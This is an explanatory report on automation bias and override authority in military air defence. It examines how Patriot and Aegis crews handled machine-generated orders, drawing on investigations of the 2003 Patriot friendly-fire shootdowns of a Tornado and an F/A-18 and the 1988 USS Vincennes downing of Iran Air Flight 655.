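# When Operators Can Question Machine-Generated Orders: Automation Bias and Override Authority in Military Command

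## How orders to fire pass between machines and people

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles, working out whose they are, and shooting down the hostile ones before they reach what the unit is guarding. Computers have done much of this work since the 1980s. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on U.S. Navy ships, detect an object by radar, assign it an identity, rank it against other threats and, if the crew has set them to do so, launch a missile at it. Eighteen countries operate Patriot, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS.

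At several points in this process a computer produces a machine-generated order, meaning an output that the armed forces expect someone to act on. Examples are a coloured symbol on a screen, a suggestion to fire, or a launch that has already begun. The operator is the person who receives the order and can approve it, carry it out, question it or stop it. Patriot crews have a formal way to refuse in every mode of the system, but it is harder to tell whether they could use it in a given minute, because that depends on the details of the sequence, the rules and the console settings.

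### One contact, from radar to launch

The U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defence divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

A Patriot battery searches the sky with an unmanned radar on a trailer. When the radar detects an object, a computer in the engagement control station opens a track, the running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The station is a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), it is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle, and two of them, an officer and an enlisted operator, work the consoles that control the fight. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides from a course at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) says that the tactical control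 officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, while the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile.

The next step is identification, in which either the crew or the computer gives the track one of a fixed set of labels. In 1987 these ranged from several grades of friend through "unknown" to "hostile". The system then works out where each threatening object is heading and when it will arrive, and pairs it with a launcher. Once a person or the computer commits to the engagement, the control station loads guidance data into a missile and starts an automatic countdown. After launch, the radar steers the missile towards the target, and the crew checks the result and may fire again.

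Bertuccelli gives rough times for these steps. Detection takes about 20 seconds. The crew then has 10 to 60 seconds to confirm the launch, the predicted point of impact and the identity of the object. Choosing a launcher and loading the data takes another 20. These are a student's round figures, and they fit ballistic missiles better than aircraft. By these estimates, the whole sequence before firing takes 50 to 100 seconds, including at most a minute for human judgement. The Al Samoud, one of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews faced in 2003, flew for three to four minutes.

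A person can still intervene late in the sequence, but the available orders stop different things. Under the Army's 2020 manual, "engage hold" prevents a system in automatic mode from engaging one specified target. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue to intercept. Only "hold fire", an emergency order, also applies to missiles in flight, and it stops them only if that is technically possible. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a two-way data link between the missile and the control station during flight, which gives Patriot a channel for such an order.

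### Who holds the authority

The crew in the shelter seldom decides alone whether to fire. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, delegates authority to engage down the chain of command. An area air defence commander, usually the senior air officer in the theatre, controls all fire into the airspace, including fire from Army units that this officer does not command. A brigade and a battalion sit between that officer and the battery. The directors at those two levels discuss identification on one voice circuit while their assistants handle engagements on another. Authority to assign an identity to an unknown contact is separate, and the highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps it.

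In the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* (2019), the unit that identifies a track passes the label to others as fast as possible by data link, voice and text, so that they can evaluate the threat and pick a weapon. Two units showing the same symbol may therefore be relying on a single judgement, and an operator who sees "hostile" on a neighbour's screen does not necessarily have independent confirmation.

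Rules of engagement set when and against what a unit may use force, and how certain it must be before firing. For air defence, the area air defence commander draws them up and the joint force commander approves them. They include a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Self-defence overrides all three, so if the computer classifies an object as a missile diving on the battery, the crew may treat that classification as enough to fire without asking anyone.

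IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. It can confirm a friend but cannot identify an enemy, because an aircraft may fail to reply for many reasons, such as a broken transponder. According to the U.S. Army's manual for the Stinger, a small short-range missile, if the coded query gets no correct reply, the device tries a less secure mode, where an answer marks the aircraft as a "possible friend". If that fails too, the aircraft counts as unknown.

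Other guidance treats a missing IFF reply more severely. The Army's 2020 manual lists the lack of a friendly code among the things that may lead a commander to declare an aircraft hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of how organisations govern automated systems, quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that told Aegis crews to suspect their own IFF equipment first and to send aircraft for a closer look. If time was short and no correct reply came, however, the manual's instruction was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A missing reply can therefore leave a track unknown or make it a target, depending on the rules in force and the time available.

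### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

The computer's settings determine how much of the sequence it carries out by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems function by function, and the systems match closely.

| What the system does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Weighs location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions, and assigns an identity |
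| Assigns the identity | Automatic identification mode | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Monitors the result |
| Picks out threatening tracks | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Engages by hand |
| Fires at tracks that meet set parameters | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the engagement |

A "doctrine" in Aegis is a rule that the crew switches on, either by itself or with other rules. One doctrine, Drop-Track, removes tracks that look like clutter, such as weather, from the operator's display. Operators can't dispute a wrongly removed track the way they can dispute a wrong label, because they no longer see it.

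Patriot has separate switches for identification and engagement, and the combination of settings matters more than the name of either one. If the crew chooses automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a person presses the button for every shot, but the computer supplies the label that justifies it. The operator's approval adds little human control unless the operator checks that label against something else.

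The Army and the Navy made opposite choices about how to use these similar machines. In 1987 the Army left the engagement mode to each unit's standing procedures. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Neither policy prevented disasters such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Aegis shootdown of 1988.

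### Consent, exception and levels of automation

Engineers distinguish between engagement modes using the terms management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it in time. Bertuccelli matches management by consent to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which is slower and demands more thought from the crew, and management by exception to the automatic mode. The practical difference is that if an operator does nothing because they are confused, busy or looking at another track, the system fires under management by exception but not under management by consent.

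The same distinction applies between headquarters. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a battery must ask a higher echelon before it engages. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon watches and steps in "on a management by exception basis". A battery that has lost all communications operates autonomously, and its commander has full responsibility. A semi-automatic battery under centralised control therefore needs two human approvals for a shot. An automatic battery under decentralised control may need none, and the two sets of people supervising it could each assume that the other is watching.

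Consent and exception are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

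The Patriot switches show that a single number can't fully describe how automated a system is. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode with automatic identification is near level 5 for the choice to fire and far higher for the analysis behind that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard for aviation equipment, leaves this change out of its definition, which describes automation as a device doing independently what a human used to do. The person who used to identify aircraft now has to judge whether a computer has identified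 them properly, which is a different skill.

### Four things a machine-generated order can be

A classification is a label such as "hostile" or "ballistic missile". Operators can reject it by assigning another identity if they have the authority and notice that there is something to question. The second condition is more likely to fail, because the system displays the label as a fact and nobody has to approve it.

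A recommendation is a proposed action, such as engaging a particular track with a particular launcher. It is the easiest output to refuse because the operator only has to withhold approval. But operators are under pressure to approve when the rules or a lack of time make inaction look riskier than firing.

In a drafted tasking, software writes an order that names a unit, a target and a time, for a staff officer to send. Headquarters now receive such drafts from AI systems. The officer can edit the draft or decline to send it, but the unit receives what looks like any other order from a superior. Its members may not know that software wrote it, and they can refuse it only by disobeying that superior.

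When the system engages targets automatically, the operator can only intervene. The operator can block a target beforehand with an engage-hold order, take the system out of automatic mode, or order hold fire once a missile is in flight. Each requires the operator to act within the time the system allows.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. A bad outcome does not by itself prove bias. If an aid is nearly always right and the operator has no other evidence, following it is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong.

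Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when Patriot operators in 2003 confirmed an engagement against a track the system had misidentified. An omission error is failing to act because no alert came. Kahn and colleagues describe a 2016 civilian case in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had been watching a film and had ignored alerts to keep hands on the wheel, died in the collision.

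Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues see a bias against automation in the case of the USS Vincennes, the Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, while the system showed it climbing. The example fits only loosely, because by Kahn and colleagues' own account the crew seems not to have recognised the information, and people cannot reject advice they have not taken in. A clearer example would be an operator who dismisses a correct alarm after two false ones.

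### Permission to refuse and the ability to do it

Formal permission to refuse is easy to find in the documents, but operators may not be able to use it in practice. The Army wrote in 1987 that Patriot operators in automatic mode "primarily monitor engagements" but can override the system by hand. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who spent decades on Patriot, describes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) how crews gradually changed from operators into supervisors of automatic controls. Designers left them the tasks the system could not handle, and few people asked during design and testing what those tasks were, whether a crew could reasonably perform them, or how to train for them. Hawley considers control effective only if soldiers are the ultimate decision makers, and soldiers who uncritically accept the system's recommendations do not meet that test,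 regardless of who presses the button.

Igor Cherepinsky, then head of autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, described the same habit among engineers outside the Army. He told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that designers who do not know how to automate something "just hand the control back to the human being", who may have no chance of success. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's inquiry, described the job of a Patriot crew as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. The right to override is useful only in that minute, and the crew must spend part of it working out that something is wrong.

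## Investigations of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, U.S. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The units had been sent to the Gulf to stop short-range ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Nobody in the units meant to fire at an aircraft, but in each shootdown the system displayed one of these two kinds of missile where there was none.

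The U.S. Army's inquiry reports are classified. The public record consists mainly of a British accident summary, short statements from U.S. Central Command, press reports, and the writings of John Hawley, the Army psychologist, who read inquiry documents in 2004. These sources largely agree about the Tornado but disagree about who or what launched the missiles at the F/A-18.

### The Tornado

The fullest account of the British loss is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft of a pair. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, just after the pilot began the descent, a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at about 17,900 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

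A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began tracking the Tornado. The display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to shoot one down in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

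The symbol was wrong because the software defined an anti-radiation missile very broadly. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were set to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began descending towards the airfield. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was also a poor check on the symbol, because a crew that took it as confirmation was counting one of the computer's own criteria a second time.

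The Tornado should have answered the query. The ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before engine start and found it working. The navigator later checked the switches at the proper times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the airmen could use them only if they knew it had failed.

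All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it at this battery. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. How much the codes would have helped is uncertain, since a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from responding in either mode.

The battery was also working without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and this may be why it never received the Mode 1 codes. Mode 4 was the crew's only means of recognising a friendly aircraft. In the Board's view, a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, adds that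 the radio relay was too slow for headquarters to correct the crew in time.

The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words. Their training covered generic threats but neglected specific Iraqi threats and the recognition of false alarms. The Board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

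U.S. Central Command reached a narrower finding, that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. The two findings are compatible, because if the crew followed the procedures, then following them could kill a friendly aircrew without anyone on the ground making a mistake.

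### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units tried to put a person back into the firing sequence. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

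Patriot missiles destroyed the F/A-18 under this arrangement, ten days after the Tornado was shot down. Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the U.S. Navy was near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports what Central Command's summary disclosed about the units on the ground. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

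*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the displays in more detail. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, later interviewed Army sources, most of them unnamed. They said that Echo, the battery near the front, saw a highly credible missile symbol unlike any of the false tracks it had seen before. The display showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on Echo's own position, and an indication that several batteries were tracking the object. The predicted impact point mattered because Patriot units did not fire at every missile. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that the units had left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where those missiles would land.

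Accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which quotes the same summary, says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. The summary also said that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated" but did not elaborate.

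According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or had forgotten it. Once the launchers were ready, the system engaged automatically. Riggs's sources had described the same sequence in February 2004, ten months before Central Command released its summary.

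Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy. In that version, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This describes how the battalion accepted the track, but it doesn't fit the launch well. Hawley's version has better support because it agrees with Riggs's sources and explains the odd phrase about launch status. If it is right, nobody decided to fire; the director gave an order to get ready, and the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown turned that order into a launch.

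The sources also disagree about what the batteries had detected. The Washington Post reports that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor flew towards this false track, switched on its seeker as it approached, and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

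The MIT physicist Theodore Postol proposed a mechanism for such false tracks. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it receives a similar radar's pulse reflected off an aircraft, it times the wrong signal. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* gives the error in path length as dL = c·dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is the time offset between the pulses and dR is the difference in the distances they travel. The radar halves the path length to get a range, so the false track appears dL/2 from the aircraft's true position. An offset of ten microseconds alone would displace it by about 1.5 kilometres. If the offset changes from pulse to pulse, the false track can also seem to move at a speed unrelated to the aircraft's.

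Postol's title calls this explanation of the 2003 cases a guess. If it is correct, the agreement between the batteries was very little evidence that the missile was real. Their radars may have created a false track by operating close together, and the command centre relied on what the batteries reported. The operators thought several sources had confirmed the missile, but a single fault may have put it on several screens.

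Investigators could not easily settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unjustified and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

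### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's whole performance in the war and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board summarised this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot fire units operating, radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. Two losses are few for that many sorties, but two of the 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

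The Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also failed to share and match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would have made sense under heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

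In the third incident the Board counted, a U.S. Air Force F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery two days after the Tornado's loss. According to NBC News, the pilot believed the battery's radar had targeted the F-16, and the Board adds that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

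### Misplaced trust and rote training

Hawley traces the trouble to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. A systems engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few friendly objects would be at that altitude, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept great risks. Patriot works lower, among aircraft, where contacts are often ambiguous. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it. Early studies found the logic too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual situations, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised operators not to use the automatic mode.

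Patriot first fired at ballistic missiles in combat during the 1991 Gulf War, and there were early signs of trouble. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriot radars picked up false targets caused by signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars. The batteries at first responded automatically, without any decision by soldiers, but units later switched to a manual mode so that operators could choose when to fire. Yet the Army came out of the war confident in automatic operation. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air-defence command, but the Army did not act on it. A senior warrant officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

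Hawley reported in 2007 that, by 2003, operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or unit procedures. The Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Crews became good at routines and mistook this for readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the batteries and the battalion command centres.

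Riggs found a similar failure to pass on warnings just before the war. According to an internal Army report, a Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks, but units in Kuwait supporting the Marines had not heard about them. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers follow an incoming missile on their screens until an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews had to learn to recognise them during live operations.

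### How much automation bias explains

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory identified automation bias among the crews as a main contributor to both losses. Testing that diagnosis requires knowing what other evidence the operators had when they relied on the system.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link, no Mode 1 codes and no time to consult headquarters, and the symbol matched what the Army had taught them to fear. They might have reasoned that most objects in that sky were friendly, but this would not have identified the track in front of them. Automation bias is therefore a weak explanation of their decision. It better describes the Army, which taught crews to trust a classifier after tests had exposed its errors. Hawley's team came close to this view, and Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the crews' shortcomings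 stemmed from decisions made years earlier by developers, testers, trainers and commanders.

The diagnosis fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. The battalion had seen false missile tracks for weeks, and its radars were showing friendly aircraft in the area. Operators could call up more data on the track, including its speed, but nobody did so before the missiles were launched. That check might have failed, since the track's apparent speed might also have been false. Even so, trust in the track was not enough to cause the launch, which also required the director to misjudge what the order would do in automatic mode.

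Ding attributes the shootdowns mainly to software. *Machine Failing* describes a "waterfall" process, in which contractors settle the requirements first and soldiers try the product only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the design. This explains the broad missile criteria and the false tracks well. But Ding also doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The actions of other Patriot crews on 2 and 3 April are evidence against this.

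The rules of engagement explain much of the Tornado shootdown. The RAF's Board found that the rules for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence. A stricter rule could have saved the Tornado even if the crew had trusted the computer completely. It would also have slowed the response to a real missile, and the crew had about a minute to act.

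Missing links to other sensors also help explain the Tornado shootdown, but they do not fully explain the F/A-18 shootdown. The units involved in the latter were in contact with one another, and this made them more confident in their mistake. An extra link helps only if the second sensor can avoid the first one's error. A radar aircraft might have done so, but another Patriot affected by the same interference could not.

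### When someone could have refused

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and the formal right to refuse to fire at any point in it. Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting, and nothing on the display gave them a reason to take that risk.

In the F/A-18 case, the best opportunity to prevent the shootdown came before the order to ready the launchers. Keeping them in standby amounted to refusing to fire, even if no one saw it that way. The director could have left them in standby while someone checked the track data, or taken the batteries out of automatic mode before ordering them readied. Echo's crew could have warned that readying the launchers would cause them to fire. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the crew realised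 this, and the order came from a superior seconds before the predicted impact.

After the launch there was hardly any chance to stop the missiles. White's father told reporters that they destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch, according to NBC News. This supports Hawley's objection to the proposed reprimand, because in those seconds the director would have had to recognise that the launch was unintended, doubt a track that three groups of operators believed, and give an order to stop the missiles.

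Another crew held fire that same night. Riggs's sources said that the symbol for the other F/A-18 changed from an unknown object to an enemy ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

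The accounts of these two refusals rest on anonymous testimony to one reporter, but they are the closest thing in the record to a comparison. Alpha was further from the front, and its officers used the extra time to look at data behind the symbol. Echo had even less outside information than on the previous night, but it had just learned how badly the system could err. In both cases, people who doubted the classification were able to hold fire with the equipment they had, and Alpha's officers did so against an order.

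### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction's effect on missile defence went untested. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

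The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal that it prevents automatic engagements, as standby did, but requires operators to consent explicitly to engaging a particular track. This addresses the fault in the F/A-18 case, where readying the equipment amounted to permission to fire.

A later Army manual, quoted by Brookings, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule would not have protected either aircraft shot down in 2003, because it applies only when the computer correctly identifies an aircraft, and in both cases the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

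Training has improved less than equipment. The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to its courses. Instructors now teach trainees how to query the system about its classifications. But Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

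The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

Allied air defences shot down friendly aircraft again in the 2026 Iran war, but the public findings are too limited to show whether automation played a part. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in early March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a report that a fighter fired the missiles, which would rule out a ground battery. According to Air Data News, neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was involved. In December a U.S. aircraft brought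 down an American F-16 in the same region. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reported two days later that the investigation was still open.

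## Investigations of the Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988, the U.S. Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was diving at them, but the ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off and recorded it climbing. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the computer displayed missiles that were not there. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two U.S. Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier. The ship's identification equipment was faulty, but the people on watch thought it was working.

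The main source on the Vincennes is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), often called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation. Unlike the Patriot investigators, his team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded, second by second, the information Aegis had on each aircraft and the buttons many of the operators pressed.

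### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The gunboats had been challenging merchant ships that morning, and one group had fired on the cruiser's helicopter. At 10:13 Iranian time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. During the fight, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. When one of its two guns jammed, the ship turned at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn was so hard that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat.

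Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Iranian military and civilian aircraft shared the airport. Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles from the ship, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Standing instructions required that label for every track originating in Iran, regardless of the aircraft's behavior.

About three minutes later, the sailor supervising identification saw a military IFF code that U.S. intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced over the ship's internal circuits that the track was a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the code had come from a different aircraft. The supervisor's device could query a chosen spot for IFF replies, but the spot did not follow the selected track unless the operator moved it by hand. It stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric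 conditions that day could have allowed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground to reach the ship. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code from take-off until the missiles hit.

Within about a minute of the F-14 report, an operator had added the label "F-14" to the large display, the captain's air-warfare adviser had reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, and radio warnings on the military distress frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter". The commander, on another ship, had no usable data link and could not check the claim. He agreed that Vincennes could engage but told its crew to warn the aircraft first.

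Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of an attacking fighter. The aircraft kept coming, and its pilot, who probably was not monitoring the warnings during the climb, answered none of them. At 10:24:05 Rogers turned the firing key. By then he had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet and eight miles away.

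### A climbing airliner and a descending fighter

The crew's accounts differ from the recorded data on the points that mattered most. The entries in the right-hand column come from several people.

| Point in the flight | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | A civilian code throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Between 25 and 20 miles away | Climbing, from 8,400 feet at 25 miles | Starting to descend |
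| 15 miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around the decision to fire | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| Missile launch, 10 miles away | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling |

For most of the flight, the crew had the correct figures and read them out in radio warnings. The warning at 20 miles gave an altitude of 10,000 feet, which matched the Aegis data. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had been calling out updates whenever the circuit was free, began reporting that the altitude was falling, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

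Some memories of the aircraft descending probably formed after the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one operator's figure of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreckage about half a minute after impact. The ship's report that day included the same figure. Several people's testimony that they saw a low altitude is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because they may have looked at their consoles while the airliner was falling and later remembered the reading as coming from before the launch.

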